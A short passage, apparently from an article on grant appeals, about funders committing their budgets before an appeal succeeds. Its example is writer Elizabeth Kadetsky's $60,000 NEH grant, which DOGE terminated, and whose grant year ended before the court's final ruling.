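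Timing is harder for a grant funder, which may have committed its whole budget by the time an appeal succeeds, so it would have to hear appeals between the screening and the peer review. The writer Elizabeth Kadetsky had a $60,000 NEH grant for a book, and says the agency required her to take a year's leave from her job for it. DOGE terminated the grant before it began. A court order in the case stopped the government from spending the money on anything else, but her grant year ended a week before the final ruling.
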